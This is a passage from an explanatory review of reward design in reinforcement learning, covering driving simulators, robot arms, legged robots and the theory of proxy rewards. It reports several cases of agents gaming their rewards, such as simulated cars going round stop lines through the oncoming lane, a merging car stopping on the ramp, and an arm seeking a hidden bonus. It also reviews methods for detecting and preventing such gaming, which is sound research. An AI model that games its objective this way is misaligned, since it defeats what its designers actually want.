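| Leaderboard 1.0 | Route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
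| LAV | Route completed | 52% | 80% | 99% |
| LAV | Driving score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | Route completed | 36% | 67% | 99% |
| Longest6 | Driving score | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. This explains how the Transformer could drive much farther than Deep Sets on the LAV routes and still score lower. For example, if each infraction multiplies the score by 0.7, a car that finishes the route with two infractions gets 49, while one that stops halfway with none gets 50. Ending a trip early can therefore increase a test score as well as a training reward.

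The multiplication also makes scores from routes of different lengths hard to compare. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) used this in *CaRL* to question the driving score of 56.8 reported for the Think2Drive system. Think2Drive handled 84 per cent of hazardous situations correctly, and CARLA's long test routes contain about 90 of them. If each failure multiplies the score by 0.65, the expected score is 100 × (0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65)⁹⁰, or about 0.6. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that the reported score probably came from different or modified routes.

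Sisask and colleagues did not aim to match Gigaflow's scores. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps. Their most useful evidence comes from watching individual failures.

About 84 per cent of the 110 red-light violations inspected for the Transformer happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. The policy had learned the training rule, which penalises a car for touching the line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red.

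The other 16 per cent were reward hacking. In the training simulator, a stop line covers only the lane that enters the intersection, so the cars had learned to go round it through the oncoming lane. The reward only weakly discourages driving against the traffic. At the weights used in the tests, a car loses 1 point for crossing a stop line on red. If the simulator compares the car's direction with that of the lane it is in, the car loses only about 0.5 points for two seconds in the oncoming lane. In half of all training draws, the weight on driving direction was at most a tenth of its test value, which made the penalty for the manoeuvre even smaller.

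Sisask and colleagues propose a penalty for driving through the intersection on red, which would close this loophole. They can't explain why Gigaflow had so few red-light violations, since it seems to have used nearly the same rule.

Stop signs differ because the reward had no term for them. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the researchers wanted cars to stop only when they had to give way. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62 per cent happened when the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24 per cent, the car stopped to give way, but before or after the line. Only the remaining 14 per cent were dangerous.

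Other tests showed that the cars avoided collisions without learning who has priority. In 63 scenes, two cars were on course to collide where a side road met a main road. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. At crosswalks, the cars stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 per cent of scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the cars drove in front of them in 15 per cent of scenes.

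### One reward term instead of many

Jaeger and colleagues argue that adding up many shaped terms is a mistake. They compared their method, CaRL, with Roach, a well-known driving agent. Roach's reward compares the car's speed, position and direction with those that hand-written rules recommend.

With this reward, some cars learned to wait at green lights. A car stopped at a red light earns the full speed reward because its recommended speed is zero. In CARLA, lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through the green phase soon earns the full reward again. Many of the policies eventually stopped doing this, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

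CaRL's reward at each step is

r = C × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Here C is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor p is 1, or lower if the car breaks a minor rule such as the speed limit. T is normally 0, but a collision or a red-light violation sets it to 1 and ends the episode. The car can earn at most 100 points, so it gains nothing by looping or waiting.

This reward fails Knox and colleagues' second check, since crashing halfway earns up to 49 points and staying parked earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that beginners would not learn to stay parked. A skilled driver still has a strong reason not to crash, because crashing halfway would forfeit the other 50 points. In their tests, CaRL hit vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. The check still matters when deciding whether a poor driver should be on the road at all, because driving scores higher than parking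 even if the car crashes on every trip.

The main evidence for the simple reward is an experiment that varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of simulated steps the algorithm uses for each update. The figures are average driving scores over five training runs, with standard deviations:

| Reward | 256 steps per update | 1,024 steps per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
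| CaRL's route reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With larger updates, the cars trained on Roach's reward got stuck in a local optimum where they did not drive on many routes. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes random variation that would otherwise help a policy escape. Large updates matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. But the simple reward did worse with smaller updates, and its best result is only 4 points above Roach's best, a little more than the standard error of the difference.

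Jaeger and colleagues raised CaRL's score to 64 by using 300 million steps and even larger updates. Roach scored 22, but CaRL had 30 times as much training data, which may explain much of its lead. A system of hand-written rules scored higher than both, at 73, though it also had advance information about which hazards it would meet. These tests used a harder version of the Longest6 routes, so the scores are not comparable with those in the Tartu table.

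Gigaflow is strong evidence against the general claim that summing reward terms prevents scaling, since it trained on nine terms for about a trillion steps with batches of 256,000. Roach's failure to scale may come from its particular terms, or Gigaflow's random weights may have prevented the same failure. Jaeger and colleagues reply that learning the many driving styles these weights produce may be wasteful. Their best agent scored 93.1 on nuPlan after a billion steps, close to Gigaflow's 93.8 after about a trillion, but total compute was similar because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster.

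Jaeger and colleagues also had to change the simple reward for nuPlan, where every episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. A car that had finished could earn no more points, so it would have lost almost nothing by crashing. They added a small constant reward for every moment the car keeps driving without a serious infraction.

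## Reaching without a distance reward: robot arms and legged robots

A distance reward causes trouble mainly on the way to the goal, where a good move can earn less than a bad one. A designer can avoid this by leaving distance out of the reward or measuring it only at the end of the episode. The agent then gets little guidance at first and may never find the goal. Experiments with robot arms and legged robots show when training still works and what else the designer has to add.

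### Three rewards for one arm

The three rewards that Vasan and colleagues gave their simulated arm came with different rules for ending an episode:

| Version | Reward at each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

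In the minimum-time version, when the arm runs out of time, the program moves it to a new starting position, deducts a penalty and continues the episode with the same target. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then arrives in 25 steps scores −385. Unlike the simulated drivers, the arm can't lose fewer points by ending the episode early.

Vasan and colleagues trained each version 30 times, on both an easy and a hard form of the task. The arms learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward. But in tests with 5,000-step episodes, the minimum-time arms reached the target about three times as fast on the easy task and twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed in the target longer. Even when scored by the guiding reward, they did as well on the easy task as the arms trained with that reward, and better on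 the hard one.

The arms trained with the guiding reward had therefore failed to maximise it. A perfect learner would arrive as quickly as possible under all three versions, since arriving one step sooner gains one point under the contact reward and slightly more under the guiding reward. The slow arms were stuck in something like the learning traps of the mazes.

The requirement to be almost still probably explains much of the extra time on target. Without this requirement, the quickest arm might swing straight through. The minimum-time reward doesn't reward the arm for staying, because the episode ends on arrival, but an arm that has learned to stop inside the target will tend to remain there if the test continues. The arms trained on the other two rewards struggled to slow down enough to meet the speed condition.

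The speed condition is a poor explanation for the faster arrivals, since braking takes time. Practice may explain part of the difference. If each approach takes 50 steps, a minimum-time arm practises 20 approaches in 1,000 steps, while an arm in a fixed-length episode practises one and stays on the target for the other 950 steps. Rare failures could also have a large effect on the averages. If one arm always arrives in 50 steps, and another does so in 98 per cent of episodes but never arrives in the rest, a test that counts a miss as 5,000 steps gives averages of 50 and 149. A threefold difference could therefore reflect reliability more than speed. Separating these effects would require training arms on the guiding reward in episodes that end when the arm stops in the target, and arms on the −1 reward in episodes that end at first contact.

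On two real arms, the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster, though they again kept the target in view for longer. Episodes ended when the target filled 1.5 per cent of the camera image for one arm and 12 per cent for the other, and the task descriptions mention no speed condition. The guiding reward also differed, as it depended on how many target pixels were in the image and how central they were, so the smaller gain has several possible causes.

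### The lucky hits that training needs

With a sparse reward, an arm that never reaches the target has nothing to learn from. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained arm, moving at random, hit the target in 20,000 steps. They found that settings with more hits led to better learning, and they suggest a minimum of about 10 hits. At that rate, one recorded step in 2,000 is a hit, and about one in eight of the 256-step training batches contains one.

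The number of hits depends on the time limit. One real arm averaged about 13 hits with a limit of 3 or 6 seconds, but only 8 with a limit of 30 seconds, probably because it spent longer stuck in unhelpful positions. In the minimum-time version, the designer can adjust this limit without changing the task, because the episode continues after a timeout.

Vasan and colleagues used this rule to set up four real robots, two arms and two small wheeled machines. All four learned from camera images within a few hours. At 25 actions per second, the preliminary count takes only 13 minutes. All four robots exceeded 10 hits, so their success doesn't show whether fewer would have been enough. For a more precise task, the designer can start with a large tolerance and shrink it during training, as Vasan and colleagues did on both arms.

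### Learning from misses

An untrained arm rarely pushes a box to a chosen spot, but it may well push the box somewhere. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, used such accidents to train a simulated arm on three tasks: pushing a box, lifting a box to a point in the air, and hitting a puck so that it slides to a place beyond the arm's reach. The reward is 0 if the object is within the tolerance and −1 otherwise. Their method, the relabelling that Trott and colleagues tested in mazes, works as follows:

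1. Run an episode with a target, and store every step with its reward.
2. For each step, choose a few positions that the object reached later in the same episode, and treat each one as if it had been the target.
3. Recalculate the reward for each substitute target, and store these versions of the step as well.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of original and relabelled steps. The policy receives the target as an input, so practice with one target can help with others.

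If a robot pushes a box that stops 12 centimetres from its target, the robot may have earned −1 at every step. If the target is then changed to the place where the box stopped, the last steps earn 0, and the episode becomes an example of how to push a box there. This change is valid because the target affects the robot's choices but not the physics of the box. The learning algorithm must be able to use actions chosen for a different target.

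The arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. But the tolerances were generous. At the end of the episode, a box had to be within 7 centimetres of its target and a puck within 20. The box is 5 centimetres wide, so it could lie entirely beside its target spot and still pass. The puck's targets came from a square 60 centimetres wide, and an arm that always sent the puck to its middle would succeed about a third of the time.

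Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried distance rewards of the form

r = λdᵖ − d′ᵖ

where d and d′ are the object's distances from the target before and after the step, and p is a chosen power. Setting λ to 0 gives a negative distance reward, and setting it to 1 gives a progress reward. None of these rewards solved any task, with or without relabelling. Adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

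They suggest that these rewards differ too much from the success test, which checks only whether the object ends up within the tolerance. The rewards also penalize clumsy handling, and some arms learned not to touch the box at all. If a box is a distance d from the target and an arm pushes it a distance s in a random direction, its squared distance to the target rises on average from d² to d² + s². A random 3-centimetre push from 10 centimetres away raises it from 100 to 109, so an untrained arm earns more reward on average by leaving the box alone. Vasan and colleagues' arm didn't have this problem, because it only had to move its own fingertip and could easily undo a mistake.

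Relabelling has a similar weakness if the arm never moves the box, because the substitute target is then where the box already lies. For the lifting task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) did not start episodes this way and reduced the tolerance to 5 centimetres. Relabelling then always failed on one of the three tasks, presumably the lifting one. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they did not need the special start if they placed some of the targets on the table.

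Relabelling did poorly in those mazes. In *Competitive Experience Replay*, Liu, Trott and colleagues (2019) trained two agents together. The first loses a point for visiting a place that the second also visits, and the second gains a point, which pushes the first to explore elsewhere. In two ant mazes, combining this competition with relabelling gave a higher final success rate than either method alone.

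### Paying a legged robot at the deadline

Engineers usually train a legged robot to walk at a commanded velocity. This makes jumping difficult, because a robot has to speed up before a gap, and it slows down after landing. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, instead gave a four-legged robot a target 1 to 5 metres away and 6 seconds to get there. The task reward is proportional to 1/(1 + d²) during the last second, where d is the distance to the target in metres, and zero before it. A robot 0.5 metres from the target, the greatest distance that counts as success, gets 80 per cent of the maximum.

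The robot can observe how much time remains, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for a real deadline. Rudin and colleagues therefore treated the deadline as a termination, which made training more stable.

They compared this with velocity commands and with the same position reward at every step. The table gives the hardest terrain on which each policy succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time in simulation:

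| Terrain | Velocity command | Position, every step | Position, last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of a step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles to walk round, length | 0.35 m | None | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

With the late reward, the robot learned to leap over gaps, climb out of pits using its knees and walk round obstacles. It could slow down or take a detour without losing any task reward, as long as it arrived in time. The late reward did better than a reward at every step on all six terrains, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit of timing, since Rudin and colleagues did no further tuning when they switched to the reward at every step.

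With either position reward, the robot also learned a new gait in which it moved diagonally, and it used less energy at low speeds than with velocity commands. These improvements therefore come from dropping the velocity command and depend little on the timing of the reward. At higher speeds, the robot trained with a reward at every step was slightly more efficient. Rudin and colleagues didn't try that policy on the real robot because it moved so aggressively that it might have caused damage. A reward of −1 per step creates the same pressure to arrive as fast as possible.

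The late reward needed several additions:

- **A full second at the target.** When the reward period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would have made a real robot crash.
- **Penalties for rough movement.** These cover motor forces, collisions, sudden changes of action, and strong accelerations of the joints and feet.
- **A penalty for stalling.** Because of discounting, effort costs less the later it comes, so the robot put off walking and then sprinted. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for standing almost still more than 0.5 metres from the target.
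- **Temporary guidance.** Early in training, the robot got a reward for moving in the target's direction. The program removed this once the task reward reached half of its maximum.

Rudin and colleagues argue that the robot can reduce its effort without sacrificing the task reward. This holds when the robot has time to spare and the reward for arriving exceeds the effort penalties for the trip. Because the program adds the penalties and the task reward together, a robot facing penalties larger than the reward gets a higher total by staying where it is.

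Training was also less reliable than with velocity commands, and a different random seed could make a run fail. The robot learned to walk in only one direction, which varied between runs, and had to turn before going in any other direction. A real robot jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed a 0.55-metre box, but the climbing required external motion capture to track its position.

Later projects kept the deadline and added more structure. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023) also needed a term to stop the robot from stalling. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a second policy chooses which skill to use, where the robot should go next and how long it has. *Parkour in the Wild* (2025) extends the approach to nine skills, including crossing narrow beams and climbing piles of boulders, but each skill needed its own training schedule and reward tuning.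 *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) notes that position rewards generally need extensive shaping before a robot moves smoothly, and uses recorded animal movements to give it a natural gait. Rewarding only the final position gives the robot more freedom to choose its route, but designers still do a lot of work to make its movements acceptable.

### Replacing the tolerance with a probability

All of these rewards still need a target with some width, or a formula for closeness. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, avoid both by asking how likely the agent is to be at the goal at a random future moment. An exact hit has probability zero, but it can have a positive probability density, which is probability per unit of area or volume. The density at a goal g, after action a in state s, is

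p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ)(p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + …)

where pₖ is the density of being at g after k steps. For a small tolerance, the probability of being inside the circle at that random moment is roughly this density times the circle's area. Maximising the density is therefore much like using a sparse reward with an extremely small tolerance.

To estimate how likely an action is to lead to a goal, the program pairs a recorded state and action with either a later state from the same run or a random state from the data. It then trains a classifier network to distinguish the two kinds of pair. If a well-trained classifier gives a goal an 80 per cent chance of being a real future state, the goal is four times as likely to follow this action as to turn up in a random draw. The policy learns to choose actions that make this ratio high.

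Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into the contrastive method used in several of the ant mazes. They describe its objective as going to the goal and staying there. On a grid, where exact hits are possible, an agent that arrives at step 50 and stays scores 0.61 with γ = 0.99, while one that passes through for a single step scores 0.006. Precision also raises the score. If a robot settles around its goal with random errors in two dimensions, halving those errors quadruples the density at the goal. With a success tolerance of 0.5 metres, reducing typical errors from 10 centimetres to 5 would make almost no difference to the score.

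In five runs per task, only their method solved the hardest arm task, moving an object from one bin to another, when the policy received exact positions. When the policy received only camera images, their method's success rate stayed below 50 per cent on this task and a pushing task, but relabelling and the other earlier methods made no progress on either. A different method, which modelled the future positions directly, did best in the U-shaped ant maze.

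Researchers usually still measure distance when they test these agents. *C-Learning* reports the straight-line distance between the goal and the final state. In *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) use a distance threshold for each task and report both success rate and time near the goal, as Swaminathan and colleagues do. One of their training formulas was among the best on success rate, but its agents tended to stay at the goal for less time. So although the ideal objective strongly rewards staying at the goal, the approximations used in practice may not make agents stay. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) also reports the two measures separately, and finds that learning from sequences of three actions more than doubles the average time at the goal.

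### Learning the time to the goal

Another option is to learn how many steps the agent needs to reach the goal, which Jiang and Qin tried in their mazes. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) explains that with a reward of −1 per step, no discounting and no randomness, the value of a state under the best policy is minus this number. Unlike ordinary distance, travel time can depend on direction. A robot may drop from a box in a second but need ten to climb back up. A distance of this kind is called a quasimetric, and it still obeys the triangle inequality, so the shortest time from A to C is never more than the time from A to B plus the time from B to C. A program can use this rule to combine recorded trips into a longer route that no robot has travelled.

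An estimate from recordings may describe how long past agents took, which can be much longer than necessary. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that contrastive learning recovers this time rather than the shortest one. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) adds that methods based on past behaviour still often do better than those that estimate the shortest time, perhaps because the latter usually build each estimate on others, so errors accumulate.

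Random wandering can also reveal how long a route is. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove for an idealised random walk that the chance of reaching a place within a very short time depends on its geodesic distance. Over longer periods, the walk shows which regions connect but loses fine detail. Their planner compares possible moves over several periods at once, and needs neither a reward nor a trained policy. In their maze tests, an agent succeeds if it comes within one unit of the goal.

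More accurate travel times don't necessarily produce better agents. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) described each goal to the policy by its distances from many landmarks, then replaced learned distances with exact ones from a map. Of nine comparisons, six showed no clear difference, two favoured the exact distances and one favoured the learned ones. Giving the policy a more detailed description of its own position helped much more, raising one method's success rate in a large ant maze from 32 to 84 per cent. However, the distances were an input to the policy, so the results don't show how well exact distances would work as a reward.

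Neither travel time nor future density accounts for damage on the way unless the designer includes it. Suppose an arm can reach a cup in 20 steps with a 10 per cent risk of knocking over a glass, or in 25 steps with no risk. The risky route scores better on both objectives. With a reward of −1 per step, the designer would need a penalty of more than 50 points for knocking over the glass to make the safe route score better. With the density objective, making the upright glass part of the goal may be enough. On a grid with γ = 0.99, and assuming the arm stays at the cup, the risky route then scores 0.74 and the safe one 0.79.

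That works because a fallen glass is still visible at the end. Energy use, noise and motor wear may not show in the final position. Bortkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are hard to express as a single state. For requirements about how the robot reaches the goal, the designer has to add penalties like Rudin and colleagues' and choose a weight for each.

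## When raising a proxy reward lowers the true one

Designers who choose penalties and weights by hand will get some of them wrong. As training raises the flawed reward, the agent may get better or worse by the standard the designer cares about. Several groups have studied when each happens for rewards in general, and most of their results apply directly to distance rewards and success thresholds.

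### Rewards that disagree about some pair of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the first reward and J₂(π) for its return under the second. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

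J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Whether raising a proxy reward can lower the true one depends on which policies are allowed. Suppose the true objective is to finish within 0.5 metres of the goal and the proxy is minus the final distance. If each robot has a fixed starting point and a fixed stopping point, a robot that stops closer never does worse on the true objective, so the pair is unhackable. The pair becomes hackable if robots can act at random. A robot that always stops 0.6 metres away never succeeds. One that stops at either 0.1 or 2 metres, with equal chances, succeeds half the time, but its average distance is 1.05 metres. Switching from the second robot to the first therefore raises the average proxy reward from −1.05 to −0.6 but lowers the success rate from one half to zero.

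Random starting positions can have the same effect. In Datta and colleagues' PointGoal tests, the conventional mapping system succeeded more often than the agent that learned to estimate its own movement, but finished farther from the goal on average.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if every stochastic policy is allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Their proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these coordinates weighted by the rewards, so a reward is a direction in the same space. If two rewards point in different directions, moving in some third direction raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The set of all stochastic policies contains policies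 that differ by a small step in that direction. So does the set of policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, so the two rewards remain hackable even when bad policies are excluded.

A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite task, is a set of separate points, so it may contain no two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, some nontrivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. The designer's proxy may not be one of these.

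Potential-based shaping passes even the strict test when its conditions hold, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. A reward for reaching the kitchen that ignores the furniture fails the test. But Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it also counts complicated behaviours that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward. Training is unlikely to find these behaviours, so a hackable proxy can be harmless in practice.

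### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens in practice. They built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling a few cars in highway traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They sorted the flaws into three kinds:

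- **Wrong weights.** The proxy includes the right considerations but misjudges their relative importance.
- **Wrong concept.** The proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, such as traffic speed on highways only.

They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest had hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

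In one traffic task, the network controls a car that has to merge onto a highway, and the proxy replaces commuting time with average speed. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Most of the cars were already on the highway and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the car on the ramp was stopped. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition, and warn that extrapolating from smaller networks would not predict it.

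Training time and how finely the network could control its actions also mattered. In the Riverraid task with wrong weights, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, letting the network choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same.

Distance rewards and tolerances fit the scheme as follows:

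| Proxy | Kind of flaw | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the straight-line distance | Wrong concept | It replaces the length of the remaining route |
| Tolerance measured in a straight line | Wrong concept | A robot behind a wall can pass |
| Tolerance that is too large | Wrong weights | Precision inside the circle counts for nothing |
| Tolerance checked only on first arrival | Wrong scope | The robot's later behaviour doesn't count |
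| Stop line that covers one lane | Wrong scope | Cars can go round it through the oncoming lane |

Sliding along walls fits none of the three, because the fault was in the simulator's physics. Pan and colleagues found a similar problem in Riverraid, where some agents survived without shooting by using a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level.

A more capable agent may escape a learning trap created by a distance reward, so greater capability does not always make the reward more dangerous. But it will also make the agent settle into a wrong optimum more reliably. The image-goal loop follows Pan and colleagues' pattern, since it harmed the largest agent most.

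Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, on a measure where guessing scores 50.

### Why the true return rises before it falls

In many of these cases, training on the proxy helps at first. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using the same space of visit counts. In a finite task, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can only slide along it. Sliding still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true return.

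Suppose a delivery robot has three hours to divide between a crowded hall, a quiet corridor and standing idle. The proxy reward measures progress and gives 2 points per hour in the hall and 1 in the corridor. The designer also cares about collisions, so the true reward is 1 point per hour in the hall and 2 in the corridor. Idle time earns nothing under either reward. An untrained robot spends one hour on each of the three options.

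| Stage | Hall | Corridor | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h | 3 | 3 |
| No idle time left | 2 h | 1 h | 0 h | 5 | 4 |
| Highest proxy return | 3 h | 0 h | 0 h | 6 | 3 |

The robot first replaces idle time with time in the hall, which is the fastest way to raise the proxy and also helps the designer. When no idle time is left, it can raise the proxy further only by giving up time in the corridor, which lowers the true return.

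Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when the next move points more than 90° − θ away from the proxy, because the true reward could then lie more than 90° from that move. In the example, the angle between the rewards is 60°, counting only directions in which the robot can reallocate its time. The first move points along the proxy, but the second is 60° away from it, more than the permitted 30°, so the robot stops at a true return of 4.

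Under this cautious rule, the robot can never reach the true return of 6 that it would get by spending all three hours in the corridor. In Karwowski and colleagues' tests, the rule always prevented the fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average. The designer also has to guess θ without knowing the true reward.

To find out how common such falls are, they generated small tasks, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with random pairs of rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, counting falls of any size. The effect was milder in short-sighted agents. This finding can be misleading for a straight-line distance reward, because a short-sighted robot behind a wall is more likely to prefer waiting to taking the detour.

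The maze failures do not follow this curve, because agents that never reach the goal have no success rate that could fall, but the image-goal agent that learned to loop does. By reporting results from the point of highest success, Yadav and colleagues were in effect using the true score to decide when to stop early.

### Staying close to a policy that works

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a definition closer to how people choose rewards. They start from a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true return than the reference policy achieves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less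 strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use.

When the rewards are distances, their correlation depends heavily on the reference policy. Suppose the true reward for the earlier robot, on the wrong side of a six-metre wall, is minus the length of the remaining route, and the reference policy walks round the wall at a steady speed. The straight-line distance to the goal grows for the first half of the trip and shrinks for the second, while the remaining route shrinks throughout. The correlation is about zero, so straight-line distance is not a proxy in this sense. If the same policy then stands at the goal for as long as it spent walking, the correlation rises to about 0.6, compared with 1 in an empty room.

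The definition also excludes many failures in mazes. An agent that started out wandering at random and ended up in a dead end may be no worse than its reference policy, in which case it has not hacked the reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation to justify a penalty for straying from the reference policy. If μ₀ is the share of visits that the reference policy makes to a given state and action, and μ is the new policy's share, they measure the difference between the policies as

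χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

The argument for the penalty is short. Express both rewards in standard units, by subtracting their averages under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations. Then

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. A new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Any increase in the proxy beyond √(1 − r²) × √χ² must therefore come from the true reward:

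true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

Suppose r = 0.6, the proxy has risen by 2 standard deviations and χ² is 5. The true reward has then risen by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² were 9, the bound would be negative, so it would not rule out a fall in the true reward.

Developers of language models already use a related penalty that compares the policies' actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the states the policies reach, because a small difference in steering can put a robot in a different room. Their version gave higher true rewards in traffic, pandemic, insulin and language-model tests.

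If the reference policy never gets round the wall, μ₀ is zero on the far side and the penalty for going there is infinite. The method can therefore improve a robot that sometimes takes the detour, but it would prevent a robot that never takes it from discovering it.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. If g is the proxy gain in standard units, the guaranteed true gain is

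r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the example above, this is 0.40 instead of 0.35. The improvement comes from subtracting g², the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy gain already accounts for.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, with r ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. It had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and competitive true returns. The better worst-case returns are partly by design, since the method optimises the worst case directly. In a fairer test on traffic and the pandemic, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations, and the new method had a higher average return across a wide range of correlations. They also found that the older method's program had not trained its estimate of μ/μ₀ for long enough. Longer training alone made the older method's policies visit fewer states that the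 reference policy never visits.

Neither method determines the value of r. Liu and colleagues chose the value with the best worst-case return. They note that the earlier work had chosen it by looking at the true reward, which a designer can't do in practice.

### A hidden button on the reaching task

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a remedy that needs no reference policy. One of its tasks uses Reacher, a two-jointed arm with a negative distance reward, and adds a hidden button that gives 50 points, once, if the fingertip stays in a small region for 15 steps in a row. The arm would lose the same amount by staying one metre from its target for all 50 steps. An agent trained with TD3, a standard algorithm, found the button when a target happened to lie in that region, and then sought it in other episodes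 too.

Their method first learns to predict rewards from random movements, which almost never press the button. It then checks each new experience whose reward is far from the prediction:

1. Train two copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. Run both copies and score them with the agent's current estimates of rewards and values, which stay fixed during the test.
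3. Keep the experience if the copy that used it scores at least as well, and otherwise discard it and restart the episode.

A copy that has learned to hold the button spends less time at the target, so it scores worse by the old estimates. Over ten runs, the method performed about as well as an agent trained without the bonus. The same was true for a running ant and a two-legged "cheetah" with simulated sensor faults. Training took 1.8 times as long as usual on Reacher, 3.0 times on the ant and 4.2 times on the cheetah.

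A much simpler method did almost as well. It fits a reward model once, to the same early data, and trains the agent on that model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. The resulting agent matched one given the true reward in five of seven tasks, including all three control tasks. The full check mattered most in a grid task where the early predictions were wrong.

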